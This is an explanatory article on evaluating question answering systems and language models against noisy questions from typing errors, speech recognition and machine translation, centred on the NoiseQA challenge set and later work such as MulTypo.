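# Testing question answering systems on the noisy questions that real users ask

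## What is a noisy-question challenge set, and why use one?

A question answering system is a computer program, such as a search engine, voice assistant or chatbot, that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Researchers usually score these systems on a clean benchmark, which is a test set of well-formed, error-free questions. But real users mistype, hesitate, speak with accents, write in a second language or use machine translation.

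A challenge set is a test set for one known difficulty, and researchers score systems on it alongside the ordinary benchmark. A noisy-question challenge set tests how systems handle everyday errors like those just listed. The builder starts with questions that have known answers and adds only noise, so any change in the score is due to the noise.

### The task and its scores

Question answering comes in several forms. In span extraction, the system gets a question and a passage, and picks out the stretch of text that answers the question. Multiple-choice tests supply the candidate answers. Each question in *QuALITY* (2021), a test on long articles, has one right option and three wrong ones. In the open form, the system gets no passage. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, define that task as taking a question string and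 returning an answer string, and let the system's designer choose the source of evidence. Their system searched more than 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text.

A misspelled name in an open question can make the system retrieve the wrong article, whereas in a span question the system is already given the right passage. Retrieval-augmented generation carries the same risk as open questions, because a program first searches a document collection with the question and then gives the results to a language model.

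Much of the early work on noise builds on a clean benchmark called SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write its 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Each worker saw a paragraph, typed up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. Other workers supplied at least two more reference answers for each development and test question.

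Rajpurkar and colleagues score answers in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the references. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the system's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that the system returns. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough", exact match is zero. Both returned words are in the reference, so P = 1. The reference has four words without the article, so R = 2/4 = 0.5 and F1 = 1/1.5, or about 0.67. When a question has several references, the scorer keeps the highest F1, then averages over all questions.

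The monsoon pair is a real disagreement between two human answerers. Differences like this, over whether to include extra words, explain most of why people scored only 77.0 on exact match but 86.8 on F1.

Word error rate measures the damage to a question, but not the effect on the answer. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the original. To build the challenge set *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) recorded people reading SQuAD questions aloud and ran the recordings through speech recognisers. One 11-word question was "How many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl?" Google's recogniser turned "Panthers" into "Santa's" and dropped "were". With one substitution and one deletion, the word error rate is 2/11, or 18%. Both errors count equally, although the missing "were" is harmless and "Santa's" removes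 the football team's name.

### Why a clean score can mislead

SQuAD looked hard at first because the best program that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for it reached only 51.0 F1. Two years later, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), some systems had outscored people on exact match.

An obvious suspicion was that developers had tuned their systems to the test set by submitting to it over and over. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, checked this by repeating the construction of SQuAD with new questions. They split the difference between a model's error L on the old test set S and on a new one S′ into three terms, where D and D′ are the populations of questions behind the two sets:

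L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket measures tuning to the old test set, the second measures the real difference between the two populations, and the third measures random variation in the new sample. When the new questions also came from Wikipedia, the two populations were nearly the same, so a large gap would have pointed to tuning. Across more than 100 models, the average difference was only 1.5 F1 points. A model's clean score therefore predicts its performance on new questions of the same kind quite well.

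The trouble starts with questions that differ in kind from the training questions, and SQuAD contains none. Its test questions come from the same pool of articles and the same instructions to workers as its training questions. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as standard across language tasks, except in benchmarks aimed at large language models, which typically come without training data. For current models, then, the match between training and test is looser than it was in 2016, but that doesn't make the test questions any less tidy.

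The workers could also see the answer while they wrote. To keep them from copying its wording, Rajpurkar and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and reminded workers at every paragraph to use their own words. Even so, *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that 53% of the single words in SQuAD questions also occur in the passage. *TyDi QA* (2020) notes that people who do not know the answer have no reason to match the wording of a text they have never seen. It gives the example "What is sugar made from?", where the asker might want a chemical formula or the name of a plant.

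Lee and colleagues found that BM25, an older keyword-matching formula, was good enough for search on SQuAD and a set of trivia questions, whose writers knew the answers. On three sets of questions from people who did not know the answers, a search component trained on question-answer pairs beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points of exact match.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found the same dependence on shared words in the models that read the passage. They trained five copies of BERT, a language model from Google, each on a different dataset, and found that more copies answered a question correctly when it shared more words with the passage. They then altered the test items for the copy trained on SQuAD, which scored 75.6 F1 on the unaltered items. Shuffling the sentences of the passage lowered the score to 70.5, and adding one filler word to the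 question ("really", "definitely" or "actually") lowered it to 69.5. The filler word did more harm than the shuffling, so the model probably wasn't reading either the question or the passage closely. Typing errors and mistranscriptions remove shared words from the question, so there was good reason to expect them to do even more harm.

### Challenge sets, attacks and changes of subject

Challenge sets come from machine translation. *ACES* (2022), a collection of challenge sets, traces the first ones to King and Falkedal (1990). In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French equivalents differ from them in structure. Three bilingual speakers then answered a yes-or-no question about each machine translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject.

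The results did not match BLEU well, the usual automatic score for overlap with a reference translation. Between two older, phrase-based systems, a difference of 2.3 BLEU points came with a gain of 1% on the challenge set. Between the better of those and a neural system, the difference was only 0.4 BLEU points, but the gain was 21%. Isabelle and colleagues still considered random test sets necessary for predicting performance on new text. They are needed for noisy questions too, because a set with an error in every question can expose a weakness but can't be used to estimate how often users run into it.

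Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, extended the approach to the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They read through the best available model's mistakes, sorted them by cause, and wrote programs to generate many test items for each cause. Some items test competence, such as reasoning with numbers. Others add a distraction, such as the empty phrase "and true is true". The noise items have a typing error in one word of the second sentence.

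The leading model scored 74.2% on the clean test but 51.1% on those noise items, the lowest of the six models, while the runner-up went from 73.7% to 68.3%. Anyone choosing between the two by clean score alone would have picked the one that typing errors hurt most. Naik and colleagues attribute the difference to the leader's dependence on a stored vector for each whole word, whereas the runner-up also built words up from their characters. They had drawn their list of weaknesses from the leader's mistakes, which biases the test against it somewhat.

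In an adversarial attack, by contrast, the attacker searches for the input on which a given model does worst. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ran both kinds of test on SQuAD with the same material. They swapped key words in a question (so that "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign"), combined the altered question with a fake answer to form a statement, and had crowd workers fix the grammar. They then added the statement to the end of the passage, where it resembled an answer but didn't contradict the real one. Each question had up to five such statements.

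When Jia and Liang added a randomly chosen statement, the average over sixteen models fell from 75.4 F1 to 46.6. When they tried every statement on the model and kept the most damaging, it fell to 36.4, so about ten points of the second drop come from the search. Human scores fell by 3.4 points with a random statement and 13.1 with the worst one. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger human drop to the selection itself, because keeping the worst result from several groups who answer the same question makes a mistake more likely to count.

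The terms are used more loosely than this distinction suggests. Naik and colleagues call their items adversarial, though no model took part in choosing each one; the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits them with the term "stress test" and lists adversarial evaluation separately. Jia and Liang also found that their models treated two different statements as the same, which is the opposite of the fault that noise exposes. A model that fails on a typing error treats two versions of the same question as different. This is called brittleness, the tendency of answers to change under meaning-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer the same and still findable.

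Changing the subject matter of a test set is different from adding noise to its questions. Miller and colleagues also built new versions of SQuAD from newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, and the average F1 score fell by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points. The human comparison group, who were researchers on the project, lost at most 3.0 points. The questions were clean, but every passage, question and answer was new, so nobody can say which property of an Amazon review made a given question hard. A noisy set contains the same questions as the clean set, with noise added, so a researcher can compare the answers one by one to see which changed.

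### Sources and kinds of noise

User-centric noise is the error and variation that arises when ordinary people ask a system questions. Ravichander and colleagues sort it by the interface people use, and the first rows below cover their three interfaces. The last row covers noise that comes from users themselves, whatever the device.

| Source | Typical errors | Clean question | Noisy version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
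| Keyboard | Neighbouring keys, missing or doubled letters | What has a Lama determined to do? | WHat has a Lama determied to do? |
| Speech recogniser | Lost punctuation, words that sound alike | What has a Lama determined to do? | what has a llama determined to do |
| Translation engine | Wrong sense of a word, changed grammar | What has a Lama determined to do? | What is a llama determined to do? |
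| The user's own wording | Fillers, hesitations, second-language grammar, vagueness | Who was the Norse leader | Who really was the Norse leader |

The first three sources together are interface noise. Whether an error preserves the meaning is often a matter of judgement. Someone who has the passage about the Lama will understand that "llama" means "Lama", but with only a search box, the same person might end up reading about the animal.

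Builders also have to decide how errors get into the questions. Synthetic noise comes from a program that, for example, replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Natural noise arises when people type or speak the question, or when their own wording passes through a real interface.

The terms "natural" and "synthetic" noise go back to Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, used a program to substitute them for the correct words in a set of talks, and called the result natural. Ravichander and colleagues count this as synthetic, because the misspellings no longer appear in the context where people made them. Their definition is better for testing, because a list of misspellings shows how people get a word wrong but not when they do.

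Even so, Belinkov and Bisk found drastic drops in translation quality. On German-to-English translation, a leading system scored 34.2 BLEU with clean text, 10.7 with the pasted misspellings, and 0.6 with one wrong key in every word. A German speaker who had never seen the scrambled sample text translated it without trouble. But the noise was extreme. The misspellings replaced about 40% of the German words, whereas the people who retyped questions for NoiseQA produced a word error rate of 7.4%.

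Models have also become more robust to noise. Otmakhova and colleagues made small spelling changes to a test of whether models can spot contradictions in dialogue. The scores of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, changed by two points or less. With around 100 items each, the tests could have missed a real drop of a few points.

Synthetic noise is easy to produce, and the builder of a challenge set can choose how much to add, but collecting natural noise takes people and time. Ravichander and colleagues still advise collecting natural noise wherever possible and using a program to generate noise only where it is not. For NoiseQA, they made both kinds for each of the three interfaces.

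## How was NoiseQA built, and what did it find?

Ravichander and five colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published NoiseQA in April 2021. At the time, few researchers had studied how models handle questions that are spoken, typed or machine-translated. Many people with visual or motor impairments rely on voice, and people who speak no English need translation to use an English system. The researchers therefore tried to imitate ordinary use rather than search for the most damaging errors.

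### The questions and the models

The questions come from XQuAD, a multilingual test that Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama introduced in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019). They randomly picked five paragraphs from each of the 48 articles in SQuAD's development set, and professional translators put the resulting 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions into ten languages. Because every question exists in every language, Ravichander and colleagues could change the asker's language and keep the content the same.

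NoiseQA added noise only to the questions, since a user's keyboard or microphone doesn't affect the passages. It used the first version of SQuAD, in which every question has an answer in its passage. A later version includes unanswerable questions, so a model tested on it might fail by wrongly predicting that a question has no answer.

They tested four models, all trained on SQuAD's clean questions:

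- BiDAF, a neural network from 2017 that matches the question against the passage in both directions and reads words partly as strings of characters.
- BiDAF-ELMo, the same network with added word vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence.
- BERT, Google's language model from 2018.
- RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pre-training.

These models scored 77.8, 80.7, 88.8 and 89.9 F1 on SQuAD's full development set. They scored four to six points lower on the 1,190 clean questions. A likely reason is that Artetxe and colleagues kept only the most frequent reference answer for each question, so the scorer could no longer pick the best match from several.

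### Making the noise

To create synthetic typing noise, a program gave each word a 25% chance of an error. In each word selected, it replaced a random letter with its neighbour in the same row of the keyboard. For example, "What has a Lama determined to do?" became "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

Three people retyped the questions to produce natural typing noise. They could see the original questions, so they had no reason to misspell an unfamiliar name, but they couldn't see their own typing to correct it. The Lama question came out as "WHat has a Lama determied to do?" Only 51.6% of the retyped questions differed from the original, so nearly half of the natural typing set is clean. In 25.7% of the retyped questions, two or more characters differed.

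For synthetic speech noise, Google's text-to-speech program read the questions in an American voice, and Google's American English speech recogniser transcribed them. For the natural set, three people recorded the questions and the same recogniser transcribed the recordings. Both methods turned the Lama question into "what has a llama determined to do", without a capital letter or a question mark.

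For synthetic translation noise, MarianNMT, a free translation program, translated each English question into German and back. The Lama question returned as "What has a Lama decided to do?", which means the same. For natural translation noise, the researchers used Google's translation engine to turn XQuAD's professional translations into English, which gave them ten sets of 1,190 questions, one for each language. The Lama question became "What is a llama determined to do?" The main results use the set translated from German.

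The synthetic speech and translation sets have lower word error rates than the natural ones. Ravichander and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, which makes the task easier for the interface. A synthetic voice is idealised, and translating a question into German and back resembles the conditions in which translation programs are trained. With synthetic typing noise, the builder sets the error rate directly, and 25% turned out to be far higher than the rate in people's actual typing.

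### Scores on clean and noisy questions

The table gives F1 for each model. The last column is the average accuracy drop over the four models, in F1 points.

| Question set | Word error rate | BiDAF | BiDAF-ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | Average drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0% | 71.96 | 75.38 | 84.66 | 84.42 | – |
| Typing, synthetic | 23.9% | 57.78 | 63.80 | 73.64 | 76.97 | 11.1 |
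| Typing, natural | 7.4% | 68.33 | 73.32 | 81.84 | 83.37 | 2.4 |
| Speech, synthetic | 16.6% | 66.39 | 70.30 | 77.02 | 81.38 | 5.3 |
| Speech, natural | 30.7% | 57.64 | 62.49 | 67.13 | 73.61 | 13.9 |
| German, synthetic | 29.4% | 68.01 | 70.05 | 79.08 | 80.93 | 4.6 |
| German, natural | 43.3% | 66.90 | 71.06 | 79.98 | 82.13 | 4.1 |

Every model scored lower on every noisy set, and human speech lowered scores the most. Word error rate is a poor predictor of the drop across different interfaces. The natural translations from German have the highest word error rate, but they lowered scores less than a third as much as human speech did. If a translator writes "decided" for "determined", the word counts as an error but the question can still be answered.

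BERT led RoBERTa by only 0.24 points on clean questions, but RoBERTa led by 6.48 points on human speech. Exact match scores followed the same pattern, with BERT falling from 72.77 to 52.94 and RoBERTa from 72.35 to 60.08. RoBERTa also led by about one point on SQuAD's full development set, so a developer using that result would have picked the better model for a voice assistant without knowing how much the choice mattered.

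Ravichander and colleagues do not explain why RoBERTa handled speech better than BERT. Punctuation may be part of the reason, since speech recognisers usually leave it out. Removing it from otherwise clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 F1. Nearly all of that drop came from losing the final question mark, because BERT scored 79.6 without it and 79.2 without any punctuation. In a repair experiment, adding a question mark to the end of each transcript raised BERT's score on human speech by 6.52 points, almost exactly to RoBERTa's score without the added mark. The researchers do not report how the added question mark affected RoBERTa's score, so RoBERTa may have gained as much and kept its lead.

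BERT also scored low on speech when it was trained separately for a later version of *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets* (2020). On the natural sets, it scored 80.1 on typing, 67.5 on speech and 79.7 on translation, all within two points of the original figures.

### Synthetic against natural noise

Synthetic typing noise lowered the models' scores by 11.1 points, and natural typing noise by only 2.4. Ravichander and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of noise, and the word error rates support this explanation, since the synthetic set has about three times as many errors. If the drop in scores were proportional to the error rate, natural typing noise at the synthetic rate would lower them by about 7.7 points. On that rough assumption, the amount of noise accounts for about five of the nearly nine points between the two sets, and something else accounts for the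 rest.

The kind of error may also matter. Ravichander and colleagues read 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where people ask each other questions, and counted 124 unintended misspellings. They classed 31 of these as typing slips, mostly missing, extra or misordered letters. Only one of the 31 came from hitting a neighbouring key, which was the only kind of error their program produced.

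In the other 93 misspellings, the writer may have thought the spelling was correct. The most common were missing or extra apostrophes, such as "its" for "it's". Neither typing set covers this kind of error well, because the program changes letters at random and the people who retyped the questions could see the correct spelling.

The synthetic and natural sets ranked the models in the same order, although the sets differ in size. On all six, RoBERTa scored highest, followed by BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that developers can use synthetic noise in place of natural noise when choosing a model. Four models are weak evidence for this, especially since BERT and RoBERTa were at least nine points ahead of the other two on clean questions, and most tests would have ranked them higher. Only BERT and RoBERTa were close to each other, and RoBERTa scored higher with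 both synthetic and natural noise at all three interfaces.

The synthetic and natural sets agree less when the models are ranked by how much performance they lost. RoBERTa lost least on every set, but BiDAF had the second-smallest loss on synthetic translations and the largest on natural ones. Synthetic noise also exaggerated the loss from typing more than fourfold and showed less than half of the loss from speech. In the notes to the released data, Ravichander and colleagues suggest using the synthetic sets for checks during development and, ideally, the natural ones for the final test.

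### What went wrong with speech

Ravichander and colleagues read a sample of 50 questions that BERT answered correctly as written but incorrectly after speech recognition, to see where the losses came from. In 14 of the 50, the transcript was meaningless. In six, the recogniser had added a name that was not in the question, and in five it had dropped a name. Two transcripts contained a word that sounded like the right one, and seven differed from the original only in punctuation.

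Those seven are clear cases of brittleness, since a person would have read both versions the same way. But no model could reliably answer the 14 meaningless transcripts. The 17.5 points that BERT lost on human speech therefore came from both the recogniser and BERT, so they don't measure BERT's brittleness alone.

When the researchers replaced one random name in a clean question with a placeholder, BERT's score fell by only 3.2%, probably because the rest of the question still narrowed down the answer.

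BERT also did worse on spoken questions that contained a number. With Google's recogniser, it scored 64.44 on these questions and 70.86 on the others, even though the written versions of the questions with numbers were easier than average, at 87.10. Part of the problem is that a recogniser may spell out a number that the passage gives in digits. When the researchers made only this change to the written questions, the score fell to 82.88. But Google's recogniser wrote digits, so its losses on these questions must have had other causes.

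The choice of recogniser mattered more than the choice between BERT and RoBERTa. Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, has a fixed vocabulary and writes a placeholder for any word outside it. When given a question about how many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl, it transcribed part of it as "friends tons of defence" and wrote placeholders for "Pro Bowl" and one other part. About half of Kaldi's transcripts contained at least one placeholder. BERT scored 43.6 F1 on the full set of Kaldi transcripts, compared with 67.1 on Google's.

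Ravichander and colleagues also split the Kaldi result into questions with and without a placeholder. They report 54.4 for questions with a placeholder and 32.3 for questions without one, but they cite these figures as evidence that placeholders hurt performance, so they probably swapped the two numbers.

### How much the speaker mattered

To test the effect of accent, the researchers had Google's program read the questions in eight synthetic voices, one male and one female for each of the American, Australian, British and Indian accents. All four models did best with an American voice and worst with the British female voice. Google had optimised the recogniser for the American accent. BERT's scores ranged from 70.56 to 77.42. Neither male nor female voices were consistently easier.

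BERT's scores varied by 34 points across four human speakers, compared with seven across the synthetic voices. The speakers read the same 100 questions, and BERT scored 67.3 for a Russian woman, 65.6 for a Scottish man, 59.8 for an Indian woman and 33.0 for an Indian man.

The two Indian speakers' scores are 27 points apart, so it would be wrong to blame the Indian accent. The researchers did not control for microphones, rooms or background noise, and they warn against using these figures to compare groups of speakers. But the figures do show that an average over speakers can hide someone for whom the system fails on most questions.

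A sample of 100 questions is also too small to distinguish models with similar performance. BiDAF-ELMo beat BiDAF on every full set but scored lower than BiDAF for three of the four speakers.

Newer models may be less sensitive to whether a voice is real or synthetic. In *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese test, five speech language models gave similar results on human and synthetic recordings of the same content. The comparison covered only casual conversation.

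### What went wrong with translation

Translation from most other languages lowered scores more than translation from German. BERT scored 79.9 on questions translated from Spanish, about the same as from German. It scored between 76 and just over 78 on those from Russian, Vietnamese, Turkish, Greek, Hindi and Chinese, and 75.5 on those from Arabic. Its lowest score was 71.0, on questions from Thai, a loss of 13.6 points compared with 4.7 for German. RoBERTa did better than BERT on every language, but it also lost the most on Thai, where it scored 74.7.

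The translation engine received each question without its passage, so it lacked the context to determine which sense of a word was meant. In "What type of Lord is Doctor Who?", "Lord" came back from Hindi as "deity", from German as "gentleman" and from Russian as "overlord". A question about a ctenophore, a sea creature, came back from German and Chinese as a question about a jellyfish. Translation also garbled names written in another alphabet or spelled by other rules. "Jochi", for example, came back from German as "Dschötschi".

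Translation sometimes improved a question. One original SQuAD question was "When would the occupation of allies leave Rhineland?" and the version translated from German was "When would the Allied occupation leave the Rhineland?"

For Hindi, the researchers took 100 questions that BERT had answered correctly in the original English and wrongly after translation, and had a native speaker judge them. The results were:

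- 30 were sound paraphrases with the same answer.
- 31 had become a different type of question.
- 12 were ungrammatical or meaningless.
- 10 had reversed who did what to whom.
- 8 had a damaged name.
- 2 had lost a word such as "the", since Hindi generally has no definite article.

In the 30 paraphrases, the translation kept the question's meaning, but BERT still failed. In most of the others, the translated question no longer had the original answer, so a better reading model would have helped little. The reversals are especially hard to notice. For example, "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?" Nearly all the words are the same, but a careful reader would now look for the wrong market. A model that only matched words might still find the original answer.

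This mix of causes applies only to the Hindi failures. NoiseQA doesn't include the same analysis for Thai, so it's unclear whether the larger loss there came from more meaningless questions or from more paraphrases that BERT couldn't handle.

### Which words the typing errors hit

Typing errors hurt BERT's performance more in content words (nouns and adjectives) than in function words (conjunctions, pronouns and articles). BERT lost 11.7 points when Ravichander and colleagues put an error in every content word of each question, and 6.7 points when they put one in every function word.

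They also deleted the words. BERT's F1 fell by about 17 points to 67.8 without the function words, and by about 19 points to 66.0 without the content words. BERT did much better with misspelled words than with missing ones, so it must have recovered part of their meaning from the remaining letters or from the context. Still, 66.0 is strikingly high for questions with no nouns or adjectives. This fits Sen and Saffari's filler-word result, which also suggested that such a model makes limited use of the question.

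Processing words as characters did not make a model robust to typing noise, although Naik and colleagues' results had suggested that it might. BiDAF, which processes characters, lost 14.2 points to synthetic typing noise and 3.6 to natural noise, while BERT, which splits words into longer pieces, lost 11.0 and 2.8.

To build a more realistic synthetic set, the researchers followed Belinkov and Bisk in inserting misspellings that people had really made, which they took from Wikipedia's list of common English misspellings. Many of the list's 4,518 entries reflect a mistaken belief about the spelling, and the researchers wanted only typing slips. They used a program that first selected misspellings a keyboard could plausibly produce, such as "adn" for "and", and then removed those that sound like the correct word, such as "artical" for "article". On 100 hand-labelled misspellings, the program's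 labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. The filtered list contained 1,742 misspellings of 1,489 words.

The researchers inserted these misspellings into 2,716 questions, and BERT scored 78.6. They report this as a drop of 6.1 points and describe it as close to what real users would experience. The comparison is doubtful because the drop is measured from BERT's score on NoiseQA's 1,190 questions, and most of the 2,716 must come from elsewhere in SQuAD. If they come from the full development set, where BERT scored 88.8, the true drop is probably nearer ten points. Neither figure estimates how far the score would drop for an average user, because all 2,716 questions contain a misspelling, while half of the retyped ones contain none.

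### Limits, and what has changed since 2021

The natural sets contain real errors, but the participants read aloud or copied questions they were given instead of asking their own. The speakers read finished sentences from a screen, so their recordings have few of the hesitations and false starts of someone still working out what to ask. Only three people recorded the full set and only three typed it, which is too few to represent the public. The researchers also tested each interface separately, although a spoken question in Thai would have to pass through both a speech recogniser and a translator.

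NoiseQA's questions keep the habits of SQuAD's writers, who could see the passage. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2022) cites a comparison with TyDi QA, whose writers had not seen the answers. TyDi QA's questions share about a third as many words with the passage as XQuAD's do. Noisy versions of such questions could be harder than NoiseQA's, because they have fewer shared words to lose, or the drop in score could be smaller, because the clean score would be lower. NoiseQA's results don't show which would happen. Ravichander and colleagues also found the typos "framd", "betwen" and "agenchy" in SQuAD itself.

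The researchers acknowledge a further weakness in the translation sets. XQuAD's Thai questions are professional translations of questions that American crowd workers wrote about English Wikipedia articles. A Thai speaker might ask about other things and in other words. This difference matters when deciding whether to translate questions at all. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) compares questions in their original language with English translations by GPT-4o. Models generally did better with the original when the questions were about matters specific to one language.

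All four models and their scores are now long out of date. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes a test of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, on 200 XQuAD questions in each of several languages. Another language model marked the answers from 1 to 5. English scored close to 5, and only 0.17 points separated the best of the other languages, Russian, from the worst, Turkish. Thai, the hardest language in NoiseQA, came second among them. The model received the questions in each language without a translation step, so the result doesn't show how it would handle NoiseQA's mistranslations. XQuAD had also been public for years, so some of its answers may have been in the training data.

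Translation appears to do less damage than it used to. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), researchers took 19 physics questions that two OpenAI models answered correctly in English and translated them into 53 languages and back. Of the 1,007 answers, 17 (1.7%) counted as wrong. The questions were multiple-choice school physics, where the answer options help a model work out what a garbled question means, and the researchers used only one translation per language. Some of the 17 may also be chance errors by the model.

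Translation mistakes have changed more in number than in kind. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) documents errors in translated versions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. In a French medical question, a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts becomes a female patient, so the symptom looks like normal development. In a Romanian law question, the estates of two dead people become their property, which, unlike an estate, cannot sue a company. In a Slovenian ethics question, two answer options have the same translation, so no model can tell them apart.

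## How much do typing errors and second-language English hurt current language models?

ChatGPT-5.2 loses less than a point on the multiple-choice test MMLU when the questions contain one typing error for every ten words, but about 15 points when a program rewrites them in a beginner's English (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*). The second figure is harder to interpret because the rewriting can change a question's meaning as well as its style.

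### How a typing error reaches the model

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *LiteToken* (2026), a study of tokenisers, gives the example of "assembly", which is a single token. The misspelling "asssembly" becomes two tokens, "ass" and "sembly". "Ass" has nothing to do with the meaning of the word, and "sembly" is rare in ordinary text.

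Tokenisers also split correctly spelled words, and this does not always cause trouble. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) shows "Ostriches" split into four tokens: "O", "str", "ich" and "es". The tokeniser normally splits that word the same way every time, so the model can learn what the four tokens mean together. A typing error produces a combination of tokens that was rare or absent in the model's training data. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to such errors. Tokenisers that use smaller pieces split a word in much the same way with or without the error.

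A typing error changes both the letters and how the text is split into tokens. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) studied the split alone by giving models the same text cut in unusual places, such as "probable" cut into "prob" and "able". At the end of each prompt, they measured how far the internal state of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, was from its state for the normally split version. As training progressed, this distance shrank in every layer they show except the last. The same happened when they added typing errors instead.

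The model had therefore learned to make up for much of the disturbance, although its training text always had the normal split. Some of the difference still reached the final layer, where it can affect the answer. The prompts were programming tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how many wrong answers come from the split rather than from the missing or wrong letters.

### How MulTypo makes typing errors

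Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that adds typing errors to text in twelve languages, using the keyboard layout of each. The user sets the rate of errors per word. With the question "Which river flows through Vienna" and a rate of 0.4, it works as follows:

1. **Number of errors.** The program multiplies the number of words by the rate and rounds the result. Five words times 0.4 gives two errors.
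2. **Word.** It draws a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more errors. The square roots are 2.24 for each of the three five-letter words, 2.65 for "through" and 2.45 for "Vienna", which add up to 11.80. "Through" therefore has a 2.65/11.80 or 22% chance of the first error.
3. **Position.** It never picks the first letter, since people rarely get that one wrong. The second letter has a weight of 0.1 and the last a weight of 0.2, and the weights in between rise evenly. In "through", the final "h" is twice as likely to be hit as the first "h".
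4. **Type of error.** It chooses replacement, deletion or transposition with a probability of 28.25% each, and insertion with 15.25%.
5. **Repeat.** It halves the weight of the word it has just changed and draws again. "Through" now has a 13% chance of the second error, and "Vienna" has 23%.

Suppose the program picks the "u" in "through". Replacement changes it to a neighbour in the same keyboard row, giving "throygh" or "throigh". Insertion adds a neighbour after it, as in "throuigh", and deletion gives "throgh". Transposition gives "throguh". MulTypo only transposes letters that a touch typist types with different hands, so it would not swap the "o" and the "u". If the first error is this transposition and the second deletes an "n" from "Vienna", the model receives "Which river flows throguh Viena".

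Zhao and colleagues tested error rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. NoiseQA's retyped questions had a word error rate of 7.4%, so 10% is the closest to ordinary typing. At that rate, rounding leaves a four-word question with no errors.

MulTypo doesn't add typos to numbers, whether they are written as digits or as words such as "three" and "hundred". It also skips any longer word that contains one of these number words, so a list that included "ten" would protect "often". Zhao and colleagues wanted to measure how well models read misspelled text, and a wrong digit would have changed the maths problem itself. But a reader can still understand "thre", and real users do mistype numbers. Because numbers are among the most important words in a word problem, the maths results probably understate the harm from the same number of typos spread over all the words.

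To check whether the errors look human, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge 30 sentences each. Half the sentences had errors from MulTypo, and the rest had errors from a cruder program that ignores the keyboard. On average, the English judges called 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo did significantly better in every one of the twelve languages except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the cruder program 6.6. The test recorded judges' impressions and did not compare the errors with recorded typing. Also, 9 of the 15 Georgian judges had only a basic knowledge of the language.

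### What typing errors cost open models

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models, and half were the same models after instruction tuning (extra training in following requests). Each prompt normally began with three solved examples. MulTypo put errors into both the examples and the test item, including the passage and answer options in reading tests. NoiseQA had changed only the question, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

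The damage depended on the task. Models were most robust when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and at the 10% rate the instruction-tuned Qwen models scored almost the same as on clean text. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, their scores fell from just over 50% to about 45%. On MGSM, a set of school maths problems, their scores fell from around 40% to around 27% at the 70% rate. Scores for Gemma's instruction-tuned models fell from about 48% to 33% on the same problems at the 40% rate.

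Zhao and colleagues suggest that errors in the text disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. Some of the loss on maths may instead come from the 200-token limit on the models' combined working and answer. If a misspelled problem leads to longer working, the model can run out of tokens before it reaches the result.

Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. The table shows the loss at the 10% rate as a percentage of the clean score, averaged over tasks and languages for the instruction-tuned models.

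| Family | Parameters (billions) | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 1, 4, 12 | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 1, 7, 13 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
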